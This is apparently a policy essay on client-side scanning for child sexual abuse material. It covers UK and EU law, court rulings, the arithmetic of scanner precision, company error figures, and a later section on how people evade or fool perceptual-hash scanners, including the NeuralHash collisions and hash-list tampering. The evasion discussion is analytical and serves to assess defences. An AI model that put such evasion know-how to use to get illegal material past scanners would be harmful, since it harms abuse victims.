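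In February 2026 Ofcom told Parliament that it had issued no notices and that the system was not yet operational, because the government had not approved the minimum accuracy standards that technology must meet to be accredited. Those standards came into force in September.

### Why Ofcom says it cannot regulate devices

On 16 November 2026 Ofcom appeared to rule out on-device scanning. Campaigners had asked for it, and the regulator replied that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices" (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). This seems at first to conflict with section 121, since a scanner for encrypted messages has to run on somebody's device.

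Ofcom regulates online services, so it cannot order a manufacturer to build a scanner into every phone. Once it has an accredited tool, it can order a messaging service to use that tool on the messages it carries. The software would then run on the phone as part of the app. Apple could presumably receive a notice as the operator of iMessage, but not as the maker of the iPhone. Martin notes that Ofcom did not rule out future client-side scanning, but left it to section 121.

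The November statement, which concluded Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2025) consultation, dealt with another part of the Act, the codes of practice. These recommend measures to whole classes of services. Ofcom now recommends that certain services use technology that can detect new CSAM. It also extends hash matching to more services and recommends it for terrorism content. According to Martin, the measure on new CSAM applies only to content that users share publicly.

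Ofcom's new rules for encrypted group chats use information outside the messages. A platform may judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms backed by a police report. Ofcom acknowledged that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". Judging groups this way is still far less intrusive than reading their messages, and WhatsApp was already using similar signals in 2021. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. They would not apply where they would materially compromise a service's security, but a service could not avoid them just because complying would be expensive or require a redesign.

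Ofcom also dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically, because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect CSAM images. It will consult next spring on using proactive technology against a broader range of harms.

### Blocking nude pictures on the phone

Britain would need a new law to make phones themselves check pictures, and the government plans one. Its December 2025 strategy on violence against women and girls aimed to make it impossible for children in the UK to take, share or view nude images. In June 2026 ministers gave Apple and Google, whose software runs almost all smartphones, an ultimatum on nudity blocking. In September the government decided to legislate for blocking by default.

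The plan would block images but does not propose reports to the police. Technically, it is closer to Apple's Communication Safety than to the CSAM detection that Apple abandoned.

The law would require the check to run, whereas families choose whether to use Apple's existing feature. A compulsory block also requires the phone to determine whether its user is a child, so adults may have to prove their age before they can use their cameras without restriction.

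Child-protection bodies want the government to consider going further. Their joint recommendations, dated May 2026 and published by the IWF (2026), call for nudity detection and blocking on children's devices, and for the government to consider requiring CSAM detection and blocking on all devices. Detecting CSAM would take a different scanner, because a nudity classifier alone would also block lawful nude pictures of adults. The phone would also need a hash list of known CSAM or a classifier that can judge age.

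### The case for making companies scan

Supporters argue that client-side scanning is the only way to find abuse images exchanged on end-to-end encrypted services, since abusers who willingly swap images are unlikely to report each other. In its response to Ofcom's consultation on notices, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) asks the regulator to encourage technology that detects and blocks child sexual abuse material before anyone can share it in an encrypted chat, which it also calls "upload prevention". Messages that are sent would still be encrypted.

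The same response urges Ofcom to keep emphasizing victims' right to privacy. This is a strong argument, because it makes privacy a reason for scanning as well as against it. Each time someone shares an abuse image, the victim loses privacy again and, unlike a wrongly flagged user, has no appeal. The IWF also maintains that matching known images is effective, already in use and protective of privacy. That claim is more convincing for a block that sends no information to anyone than for a system that reports its users.

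In their June note, EU governments defend voluntary scanning by saying it plays a valuable role in identifying and rescuing victims. According to the German cable, a Commission representative added that legal uncertainty is one reason not all providers currently scan on a large scale throughout the EU. A coalition of children's organisations, quoted by the network Eurochild in December 2025, wants a permanent legal basis that covers grooming as well. Hash matching cannot detect grooming, such as a conversation in which an adult is persuading a child to send a first picture.

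Some of the evidence does not support the argument well. According to the cable, Spain's representative mentioned that a Spanish organisation had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. If outsiders could find them, the videos were probably public, and under the Cypriot compromise companies could search public content without any special legal basis. The finding shows that platforms miss a lot, but not that they need to scan private messages. It would be more useful to know how many cases companies find by matching known images in private messages, and how many more they would find with classifiers for new images and grooming.

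### The legal objections

Most of the legal objections are about proportionality, the principle that the state may limit a right only as far as a legitimate aim requires. Opponents object to searching millions of people to find a few, though they rarely dispute the aim itself. They can cite rulings from Europe's courts that support this objection.

In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments could require automated analysis of everyone's traffic data only against a serious threat to national security, and only for a limited time. Traffic data shows who contacted whom and when. The Council's lawyers relied on this case in April 2023 when they examined the Commission's detection orders. They reasoned that if the court permits general screening of traffic data only for national security, it is unlikely to permit general screening of content, which reveals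 more, to fight crime. Their advice did not bind the governments, but it was awkward for them because it came from inside the Council.

The European Court of Human Rights addressed encryption in *Podchasov v Russia*, decided in February 2024. Russian law required messaging services to store users' communications and give the security services whatever they needed to decrypt them. In 2017 the security service demanded that Telegram provide this information for six users suspected of terrorism. Telegram refused because the suspects' messages were end-to-end encrypted and it could not help without weakening encryption for everybody. Anton Podchasov, who used Telegram, complained that the order threatened his privacy too.

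The court agreed with him. It ruled that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate, because weakening encryption for six suspects would affect all users, including those who posed no threat, and the police have other ways to investigate. It also condemned Russia's blanket storage of communications and the security services' access to them without adequate safeguards.

The court in *Podchasov* did not decide that compulsory client-side scanning is illegal. A scanner on the phone requires neither stored messages nor decryption keys, and the British Act has many safeguards that the Russian law lacked. But the court's main concern about encryption, that a measure against a few people exposes everyone, applies to a scanner at least as well as to a back door, because a scanner examines innocent users' messages by design. British courts must take the judgment into account,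 so a company that received a notice covering an encrypted service would almost certainly rely on it.

Supporters of scanning also have a precedent, *K.U. v Finland* (2008). Somebody had placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law did not allow the police to obtain the advertiser's identity from the internet provider. The human rights court found that Finland had failed to protect the boy, and that confidentiality must sometimes yield to the prevention of crime. Governments therefore have a duty to act against online abuse, but the case concerned one suspect and one known offence, so it is a better precedent for Parliament's targeted orders than for scanning everyone.

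The German Bar Association applies the objection to voluntary scanning too. Its president, Stefan von Raumer, argues that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful just because companies choose to do it. He would allow searches of private messages only for known material, against identified suspects and on a judge's order, with protection for lawyers' communications. Gregorová expects the courts to strike down any text that permits mass surveillance, and says this is why Parliament is inflexible.

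*Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025), by the free-expression group Index on Censorship, argues against section 121. The group points out that journalists' sources, dissidents and members of victim support groups all depend on encrypted messages. Because some of the people who need confidential messages are survivors of abuse, the issue is more complicated than the usual picture of a conflict between children's safety and other people's privacy.

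| Measure | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU orders to scan everyone's encrypted messages | Dropped: Parliament rejected them in 2023 and the Council in 2025 |
| EU permission to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily | Enacted and in use until April 2028 |
| Permanent EU law on detection | Proposed, with a trilogue on 8 December |
| British Technology Notices, which can cover encrypted messages | Enacted, but with no accredited tool announced |
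| Ofcom's new code measures on CSAM | Proposed, awaiting Parliament's approval |
| British nudity blocking on phones by default | Proposed |

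## How many of a scanner's alarms are right?

A scanner's precision, the share of its alarms that are right, depends heavily on how rare the targeted content is, and companies report very different figures. Google's reviewers confirmed more than 99% of the alarms raised in 2024 by matching content on its communication services against known images. Only 0.4% of the alarms were right when Amazon scanned web data for its AI models in 2025.

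### The arithmetic of rare content

Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate (the share of targeted items that the scanner flags) and *f* the false positive rate. Of everything scanned, a share *b* × *d* produces true alarms and a share (1 − *b*) × *f* produces false ones. Precision is the true alarms divided by all alarms:

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

A hypothetical messaging service carries 10 billion items a day, one in a million of them illegal. Its scanner catches 90% of the illegal items and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. There are 10,000 illegal items, so the scanner raises 9,000 true alarms. But it also flags about 10 million harmless items, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is right. If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each alarm, the service would need roughly 3,500 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

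A better detection rate would hardly help. If the scanner caught every illegal item, it would add 1,000 true alarms and still raise 10 million false ones. Only a much lower false positive rate makes a difference:

| Harmless items wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 47% |
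| 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 | 99% |

Half the alarms are right when the scanner wrongly flags 0.9 of every million harmless items. A service can also get about half right by adding a second check. If that check removes 999 of every 1,000 false alarms and keeps all the true ones, 10,000 false alarms and 9,000 true ones remain. This works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The same arithmetic applies to any monitor that looks for something rare, including an AI company's misuse classifier.

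The invented base rate is close to a real one. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) is its second evaluation of the EU's temporary rules on voluntary scanning. It reports that Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM, or about 2.7 in a million. LinkedIn found one illegal image among more than 24 million images and videos from the EU. Neither count includes material the scanners missed, so the true base rates may be higher.

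Suppose Microsoft and LinkedIn both used a scanner that wrongly flagged one item in a million. Microsoft would get 2.7 true alarms for every false one, a precision of 73%. LinkedIn would get one true alarm and 24 false ones, a precision of 4%. One service's precision is therefore a poor guide to another's, even if both use the same software.

The Commission overlooks this when it cites a figure from Thorn, the child-safety technology group. It writes that Thorn's classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate", but precision alone does not determine the false positive rate. Both figures can be true only if at least 9% of the items in the test were CSAM. The invented scanner has the same false positive rate, but its precision is 0.09%.

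### What a threshold does

A scanner can also require several matches on one account before it raises an alarm. Apple's abandoned system required 30, and the company published the error figures it used to set that threshold.

Apple compared 100 million photographs that were not CSAM with hashes from NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. It then assumed a higher rate of one in a million, in case real photo libraries produced more false matches than its test had. Apple called this a margin of two orders of magnitude, although it is a factor of about 33. It aimed to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

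At one false match per million images, a library of 100,000 harmless photos will contain 0.1 false matches on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.999999 raised to the power of 100,000, or about 90.5%, so about 9.5% of such libraries contain at least one. Among a million people with libraries of that size, a system that flags people after a single match would wrongly flag about 95,000.

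If errors are independent, meaning that a false match on one photo doesn't make a false match on another more likely, the chance of 30 or more false matches in the same library is about 3 in 10<sup>63</sup>. For a library of this size, a threshold of eight would meet Apple's target. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains that Apple chose 30 by assuming a library bigger than that of any current iCloud user and solving for the threshold. With a threshold of 30, the same formula gives a library of between five and six million photos.

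The weak point is the assumption that false matches are independent of one another. People photograph the same subject repeatedly, often several times within a few seconds. Near-identical shots tend to get the same fingerprint, so if one falsely matches an entry on the list, the others may too. In an extreme case, a library of 100,000 photos would consist entirely of sets of 30 near-identical shots, with all the photos in a set sharing a fingerprint. The library would then have only about 3,300 chances for an error, but each error would produce 30 false matches. At Apple's assumed rate, about one such library in 300 would cross the threshold, unless the system counted near-duplicates only once.

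Open Privacy's critique of Apple's parameters raised a related objection. Outsiders knew almost nothing about the 100 million test photos, and NeuralHash might not perform equally well on every kind of image. Apple did test about 500,000 pornographic pictures separately and found no false matches. But if the true error rate were six in a million, a test of that size would still find none about one time in twenty, so the result cannot rule out a rate well above the worst case Apple assumed. Even at that rate, 30 independent errors in a 100,000-photo library are practically impossible, so a higher rate alone would not defeat the threshold. The greater danger is errors that cluster in one person's photos, which someone could cause deliberately by planting false matches.

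Apple's second perceptual hash and its human reviewers would have caught many of these cases, but nobody knows how many because the system never ran. Apple's Communication Safety runs on phones but sends no results to Apple, so there are no public error figures for it either. Nearly all the field data therefore come from scanning on servers.

### What companies told the EU

The EU's temporary rules required companies to report how often their scanners were wrong. The five companies that submitted reports calculated their errors in different ways:

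| Company | Error ratio, 2023 | Error ratio, 2024 | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm, out of all hash matches |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, out of all items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Reversed account restrictions, out of all appeals (zero out of zero) |
| Microsoft | None | None | Too little data, according to the company |
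| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Automatic flags for grooming or new CSAM on which moderators took no action |

None of these figures is a false positive rate in the usual sense, which is the share of all harmless items that a scanner flags. Google's figure comes closest to showing how many alarms are right. Its reviewers rejected 10 of 1,834 matches in 2024, so 99.5% were right by Google's judgement. The counts are small because they cover only the services under the temporary rules.

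Meta's ratio is weaker evidence than Google's, though it looks better, because it counts only the mistakes that users successfully appealed. In 2024 Meta acted on about 1.5 million items. Users appealed 76,900 of them, and Meta restored 1,800, or 2.3% of those appealed. If the items nobody appealed were wrong equally often, Meta made about 35,000 mistakes. The real number is probably lower because innocent users have more reason to appeal, but some may give up or never learn that they can.

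The Commission also cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool for matching known images, produces no more than one false positive in 50 billion. It does not specify whether this means 50 billion scanned images or 50 billion comparisons between two images. If it means images, the invented messaging service would have one false alarm every five days. If it means comparisons, the error rate per image could be far higher, because a scanner checks each picture against millions of hashes. Under either reading, the estimate leaves out false alarms caused by wrong entries on the hash list, which would match harmless pictures perfectly.

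### Amazon's million false alarms

Amazon's experience is a reason not to assume that hash matching is always accurate. In 2025 the company scanned billions of images and videos from the public web for known CSAM before using them to train its AI models. It removed 1,098,047 items and reported them to NCMEC as suspected CSAM.

When Amazon later had people review the items, they found that only 4,376 were CSAM. The other 1,093,671, or 99.60%, were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports. Since Amazon scanned billions of items, the scanner was probably wrong about fewer than one in a thousand. As in the invented example, that error rate was still far too high. Loose matching criteria could produce such a result, and Amazon writes that it has since improved its detection to reduce false positives substantially.

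Amazon got a very different result from Amazon Photos, its storage service for customers. There it used Thorn's hash-matching software, had people verify the matches, and then reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts. In the training-data project, people checked the results only after more than a million reports had gone to NCMEC.

Those reports gave the public a confused picture for months. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, calling the volume "really an outlier". Amazon and its subsidiaries had made 64,195 reports in all of 2024. Because NCMEC counted the new reports as related to generative AI, readers could easily think they showed a surge in AI-generated abuse images. After Bloomberg's story, a commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society explained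 that Amazon had instead found matches with known images of real victims. Amazon's review then showed that almost none of the matches were correct.

NCMEC's figures for 2025 still include these reports, which make up about 5% of the 21.3 million the CyberTipline received and 1.1 million of the 1.5 million related to generative AI. Without them, NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made CSAM. That is a serious problem, but the count is less than an eighth of the 1.5 million headline figure.

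### From an alarm to a police case

A report can be useless to the police for several reasons. The scanner may have made a wrong match. The match may be correct, but what the user did may not be a crime in their country. Or the report may contain too little information to act on. A better scanner would fix only the wrong matches, though critics often call all of these false alarms.

The most frequently quoted figure comes from Germany. The interior ministry, federal police and federal commissioner against child abuse say that the police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). Of these, 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and 99,375, or 48%, were not. The proportion was about the same in 2023 and had changed little by June 2026, when *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) found that the police were still receiving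 more than 500 reports a day.

Some of the irrelevant half may be wrong matches, but others may correctly identify material that American companies report and German law does not punish. Sweden told the Commission that not all the reports it receives involve crimes under Swedish law. The German figure therefore doesn't justify calling the whole irrelevant half "Falschmeldungen", or false reports, as Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left party member of the German parliament, does. The distinction is little comfort to the users, because either way a company has sent their private pictures to the police without a crime to investigate.

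Many of the relevant reports do not become separate cases. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the head of the German federal police said his office passed about 16,000 cases from the 2024 reports to the state authorities. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, whereas in 2022 it received 7,556 reports and opened 2,474 cases. These ratios understate how many reports are useful, because several reports can concern the same user. But the Danish figures suggest that more reports need not lead to more investigations.

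According to NCMEC's latest figures, more than 10% of industry reports in 2025, or over two million, lacked the information needed to work out where the offence took place. NCMEC also classed more than 4.5 million reports as "informational". That category includes reports with too little detail, but also reports of viral images that many people have already reported, so it is not a count of errors.

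NCMEC lists twelve companies for which it could not determine the jurisdiction in more than half of the reports. They include several AI companies, among them Amazon AI Services, X.AI, Invoke AI and the chatbot company Character Technologies, as well as older kinds of service such as Zoom and Grindr. Almost all of Amazon's training-data reports were wrong, and they contained no usable information about an offender or a victim. NCMEC writes that Amazon, X.AI and Grindr improved considerably in early 2026.

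Wrong accusations can get through several checks. Google's reviewers did not clear Mark, the San Francisco father who photographed his son's infection for a doctor. They saw the same pictures as the classifier, but not the conversation with the nurse that explained them. Human review may therefore remove fewer errors than we would expect if the two checks made mistakes independently.

The police can make such mistakes too. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the German federal police accused a hosting company of distributing child sexual abuse material. The accusation concerned two legal YouTube videos. Meister concludes that the police had obviously not checked them. The police admitted the mistake only after he asked about it.

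### Victims found and offenders convicted

Scanning can be useful even when its precision is low. Of the 21.3 million reports in 2025, NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 to the police because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. That is about one report in 400, but each may concern a child who can still be protected. More than 800 reports involved an offender who had travelled to meet a child. Some of these reports came from the public or from users, and NCMEC does not give a separate figure for those that came from scanning.

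Police forces say they depend on the reports. Europol, the EU's police agency, processed 1.1 million of them for 24 European countries in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, stressed their importance to investigations. A German parliamentary paper, Bundestag (2025), attributes a considerable part of the cases police solve to NCMEC's reports. The head of the German federal police said 75% of leads allow his office to identify a suspect.

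It is much harder to find out how many children were rescued or offenders convicted because of scanning. EU countries told the Commission they had identified 22,473 child victims in 2024. Germany accounts for 19,344 of them, but its figure covers all investigations, including those into abuse that had nothing to do with the internet. Austria counts only children it identified through NCMEC reports, and it found six in 2024 from more than 18,000 reports. But the Austrian figure may miss some of the benefit, since an image on an Austrian's account can help police find a child in another country.

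The conviction figures have the same weakness. Only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that all the convictions they counted resulted from NCMEC reports. Sweden recorded 123 in 2022, 95 in 2023 and 14 in 2024, and Estonia recorded 1, 13 and 4 in the same years. The Swedish figures cover only final judgments, so the fall may partly reflect cases that are still in the courts.

The Commission found such data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the temporary rules were proportionate, but saw no indications that they were disproportionate. It also rejected any numerical standard based on how many children were rescued, because abuse does so much damage to a child's life. The companies had not told the Commission whether they were using the least intrusive technology available, which is part of a proportionality test. The Commission's first evaluation, in December 2023, had already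 found large gaps in the data, which companies and governments had still not closed two years later.

In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer calls this reasoning an argument from ignorance and objects to making the rules permanent when the Commission cannot link scanning to convictions. He is right that a lack of evidence of harm does not show that scanning is proportionate, particularly when the people who run the system failed to collect the data. But the missing data do not show that scanning fails either, and the urgent reports are a good reason to doubt that it is ineffective.

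NCMEC reports about the EU that came from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes part of the fall to services adopting end-to-end encryption. If governments had kept consistent records of which reports led to victims, they could now estimate how many victims the lost reports would have led to.

Then the temporary rules lapsed in April 2026. The German federal police had warned that reports would fall drastically, but they fell only slightly, and the police found no concrete connection between that fall and the lapse. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would go on scanning on other legal grounds, so companies did not need this particular law to keep reporting. Meister draws the broader conclusion that the law was unnecessary, but the lapse did not show what would happen if companies stopped scanning.

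### Known images, new images and grooming

The most accurate scanners may not be the most likely to stop ongoing abuse. Hash matching removes known images, which matters to the people in them, and someone who shares such images may also be abusing a child. But the victims in them may have been identified long ago. Romania, which reported no victims to the Commission, explained that most of the material it received was already known internationally.

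NCMEC uses hash matching partly so that its analysts can concentrate on newer images that may show a child who is still being abused. Once staff have labelled a file, software recognises later copies. In 2025, 13.9 million of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted were unique, as were 7.3 million of the 26.3 million videos.

On some services, a scanner for known images would find almost none of the abuse. In 2023, Yubo suspended 7,720 accounts in the EU: two for sharing known CSAM, 938 for sharing new CSAM and 6,780 for soliciting or sexually exploiting a child. If a rule had limited Yubo to hash matching, the company would have avoided nearly all the false alarms about innocent users, but it would also have missed nearly all the abuse it acted on.

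Grooming also makes up a growing share of reports. NCMEC received about 32,000 grooming reports concerning the EU in 2023 and 106,000 in 2024. Its worldwide reports of online enticement, a broader category, reached 1.4 million in 2025. Part of this growth comes from a 2024 American law that required companies to report enticement, so the figures do not measure how much enticement itself increased.

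Grooming-detection software scores conversations for suspicious patterns and sends those above a chosen cut-off to a moderator. The Commission cites a 2025 review by Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues in which such methods reached 92% accuracy. Accuracy here means the share of all judgements that are correct, which is a poor measure of performance when the target is rare. If one conversation in a million were grooming, software that never flagged anything would be 99.9999% accurate.

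Yubo's 87% for 2024 is more informative because it is the share of flagged cases that moderators confirmed. At that rate, strangers read 13 innocent conversations for every 87 that gave cause for concern. Many people would accept that on an app where grooming is a known problem. A share that high is unlikely on a general messaging service. If grooming were ten times rarer there, the same software at the same setting would be right about 40% of the time, and if it were a hundred times rarer, about 6%.

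## What happens when people try to defeat or trick a scanner?

Most published error rates describe scanners that nobody is trying to fool. For example, Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, report that PhotoDNA's rate of one false positive in 50 billion comes from private tests without an adversary. Ian Levy was then technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. They defend client-side scanning, though they say their paper is not government policy. Once people try to fool a scanner, its errors depend on how hard they try, so tests on ordinary photographs cannot predict those errors.

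### Kinds of deliberate failure

Research has shown that a determined person can usually alter a known image so that a perceptual hash no longer matches it but people still see the same picture. Using this method to get illegal content past a scanner harms the victims, whose images keep circulating, and any child whose abuse a report would have revealed.

People can also make innocent content match, either to frame somebody or to swamp reviewers with false alarms, which harms children whose cases are waiting in the same queue. Levy and Robinson think the existing checks deal with framing, because a company moderator, NCMEC and the police normally each examine a case before anyone acts on it. But they add that a few companies skip the moderator. Amazon made a million mistaken reports that nobody had checked first.

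Human review does not protect someone who has been sent real abuse images, because the match is correct and a reviewer will confirm it. Abelson and colleagues write that people already harass journalists by sending them such images and then reporting them, and that automatic reporting might allow this on a larger scale.

Tampering with the hash list affects everyone whose content is scanned. Adding an entry makes the scanner flag anyone who shares that picture, whatever it shows, while removing one protects people who share the picture it matched. Critics usually worry about governments adding entries. Levy and Robinson also worry about insiders. They think it sensible to assume that at least one person who helps manage the databases has a sexual interest in children, since no vetting catches everyone. They propose a safeguard similar to Apple's published fingerprint of the list, but with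 comparisons that fail if the list differs from its published state. Auditors would also check that the list contained only CSAM, which would require legal changes. Such an audit would catch a harmless picture on the list but might not reveal that an illegal one was missing.

If the list of fingerprints leaks, the victims are harmed again. Abelson and colleagues report that PhotoDNA fingerprints retain enough of a picture to produce a crude thumbnail, in which a face may be recognisable. Apple's shorter fingerprints appear to reveal much less. A leak could also show offenders which images the authorities already know about.

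### Why a scanner on the phone is harder to defend

Attackers, such as spammers, also target scanners on servers, but they can learn more about a scanner that runs on a phone. A server's operator can keep the software private and see who is testing it. According to Abelson and colleagues, the only real defence known against attempts to extract a model or its training data is to run the model on a trusted server, watch the queries and cut off suspicious ones. A phone's owner can study its scanner for as long as they like without anyone noticing. Apple's design hid the match results from the phone, but not the algorithm that computed the fingerprints.

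Defenders also react more slowly. A company can change a server-side scanner for all its users at once, but a new version of an on-device scanner has to reach every phone. Many Android phones would never get it, because their manufacturers stop updating models that are no longer on sale.

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a defence that cuts the average success rate of evasion from 98.6% to 11.8% when attackers know everything about the hash, and from 20.6% to 1.3% when they cannot see how it works. The gap between 98.6% and 20.6% suggests how much an attacker gains from having the algorithm. The defence would help less against CSAM than these figures suggest, because part of it requires a platform to prepare each image before publication, which is impossible for abuse images already in circulation.

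The algorithm can be kept off the phone. Levy and Robinson describe a design in which the phone sends the encrypted picture to several servers, which compute the fingerprint together without any of them having access to the unencrypted picture. Users would have to trust the servers' operators not to collude, and messages would probably take longer to send.

A badly written scanner can also endanger the device it runs on. China required a filtering program called Green Dam on all PCs sold there from 2009, and a flaw in it let any website the user visited take control of the computer. Levy and Robinson reply that companies would write and update scanning code to the same standard as the rest of their apps. That is a fair answer for a well-run messaging app, but the extra code would still process pictures from strangers, so mistakes in it could be dangerous.

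### The NeuralHash collisions

On 18 August 2021, within two weeks of Apple's announcement, a developer using a pseudonym published a version of the NeuralHash algorithm that had been hidden in existing iPhone software. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported the same day that another user had then produced a collision. Within 48 hours, according to Abelson and colleagues, anonymous people had made several pictures match fingerprints chosen in advance.

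Apple told the news site Motherboard that this was a generic version of NeuralHash, not the one it would use. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. iMore's *Apple responds to highlighted 'flaws' in iPhone CSAM scanning tech* describes Apple's better argument, which was that it had expected collisions and would catch them later with a second, secret perceptual hash on its servers and with human review.

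This largely settles the fear that someone could use doctored pictures to frame an innocent person. An attacker would need fingerprints from an encrypted list and about 30 matching pictures in the victim's iCloud library. Those pictures would also have to match under a hash the attacker had never seen and then look like child abuse to a reviewer. Nicholas Weaver, another researcher quoted by MacRumors, said attackers could only "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images" until Apple filtered them out.

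Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* also concluded that little had changed, but was less confident about two of these obstacles. It expected at least some of the listed fingerprints to become known. It also noted that the second hash helps only if its mistakes are independent of NeuralHash's. If both hashes rely on similar features of a picture, an image that fools one may fool the other. Apple could have published statistics on how often the two made the same mistake, but publishing the second hash itself would have removed the protection it provided.

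Apple's answer therefore implies that the system depends on secrecy. Apple had asked the public to trust the scanner because researchers could inspect the code on the phone. But to protect against people who exploited that code, it relied partly on a second scanner that nobody outside Apple could inspect. Security engineers prefer to keep only the keys secret, because they can replace a leaked key. If a secret hash function leaks, someone has to design a new one and the curators have to fingerprint every image again. The second scanner also needed a readable copy of each suspect picture on Apple's server, so an encrypted messenger could use the same defence only if flagged pictures left the conversation.

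The second hash and the reviewers don't address evasion either, since they would never see a picture that NeuralHash had missed. Educated Guesswork identified only one main countermeasure, keeping NeuralHash secret, which would have undermined Apple's promise that outsiders could verify the system. It added that the design relied on the assumption that nobody would seriously try to evade it, because anyone could avoid the scan by switching off iCloud Photos. Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, wrote more harshly that Apple "never seemed to consider the adversarial context of the system as a whole". That criticism is fair about evasion but unfair about false matches, which Apple had discussed in its threat model before the collisions appeared.

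### Looser and stricter matching

An operator can catch more altered copies by accepting less similar fingerprints. Many perceptual hashing systems count the bits that differ between two fingerprints and accept a match up to some limit. With a 96-bit fingerprint, the length NeuralHash appears to use, an entry on the list matches only one possible fingerprint if every bit must agree. If one bit may differ, it matches 97, and if up to five may differ, it matches about 65 million. False alarms do not grow by the same factor, because real photographs are not spread evenly across the possible fingerprints, but each increase in the limit admits more unrelated pictures along with the altered copies.

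This is a poor trade-off when illegal content is rare. Suppose the invented messaging service, with 10,000 illegal items among 10 billion a day, uses a strict setting that catches 90% of the illegal items and wrongly flags one harmless item in 10 million. It gets 9,000 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day. A looser setting catches every illegal item but wrongly flags one harmless item in 100,000. This adds 1,000 true alarms and 99,000 false ones, and the share of alarms that are correct falls from 90% to 9%. Abelson and colleagues warn that a scanner loose enough to catch deliberately altered copies would flag far too many images for people to review.

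Operators therefore tend to choose strict settings. Levy and Robinson say that providers configure their current scanners for very high precision and would need to do much the same on encrypted services. Apple's design could not be loosened because it required identical fingerprints. That requirement could have caused problems even without an attacker, since different Apple devices can compute slightly different fingerprints for the same picture. According to Educated Guesswork, Apple would have had to make the results consistent or put every variant on the list.

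### How capable are offenders?

Strict matching leaves room for evasion, but defenders of scanning often reply that most offenders take no precautions. Levy and Robinson make a weaker claim. They divide offenders into four classes, from people starting to explore a sexual interest in children to those who abuse children in person, and expect each more extreme class to be smaller. Beginners, the largest class, generally have "low sophistication operational security", which means they do little to hide. One purpose of scanning would be to find them early and dissuade them from going further. Levy and Robinson give no figures for how many offenders take precautions, but they knew of no real-world attacks on perceptual hashing in more than a decade of widespread use.

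The number of reports gives this argument some support. Companies have said openly for years that they look for known images, yet people still upload enough of them to generate millions of reports. But not all of these people are careless offenders. Levy and Robinson attribute about three million reports to the viral spread of a single video, mainly by people who were outraged and wanted to help the child.

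The lack of known attacks is weaker evidence. Successful evasion produces no report, so it could happen often without anyone finding out. That decade of experience also comes mainly from scanners on servers, including PhotoDNA, which Microsoft provides only under a nondisclosure agreement, so it is weak evidence of how people would treat a scanner they could take apart at home.

Critics object that a mandate would lead people to find ways to avoid scanning. Abelson and colleagues expect motivated groups to move to apps without a scanner, even if most people stay where their friends are. If governments required scanning only on phones secure enough to protect the hash list, people would also have a reason to buy less secure phones.

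Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from Levy and Robinson themselves. They write that offenders constantly change their tactics and exchange tips on avoiding detection, and that some beginners find instructions or are directed to them. They also cite Abdul Elahi, a British offender who moved his victims from the websites where he had met them to WhatsApp as soon as he could. Switching apps takes no technical skill, and harder precautions become easy once somebody writes instructions. The typical offender's skill therefore matters less than whether skilled offenders share what they know.

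How much evasion matters depends on the crime. In grooming, the scanner on the child's phone keeps working whatever the offender does to his own phone, and a child is very unlikely to install a modified app. Levy and Robinson are persuasive here, but their argument supports scanning children's phones, which would take a much narrower mandate than scanning everyone's. When offenders exchange images with each other, nobody in the conversation wants the scanner to work, and Levy and Robinson expect these offenders to use modified apps that do not report accurately.

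When offenders adapt, the remaining alarms would also become less reliable. Suppose offenders learned to hide nine in ten of the illegal items that the invented service catches under its strict setting. True alarms would fall from 9,000 a day to 900, but the 1,000 false alarms would remain, because innocent users have no reason to change their behaviour. The share of correct alarms would drop from 90% to 47%.

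## Can a scanner be kept to the purpose it was built for?

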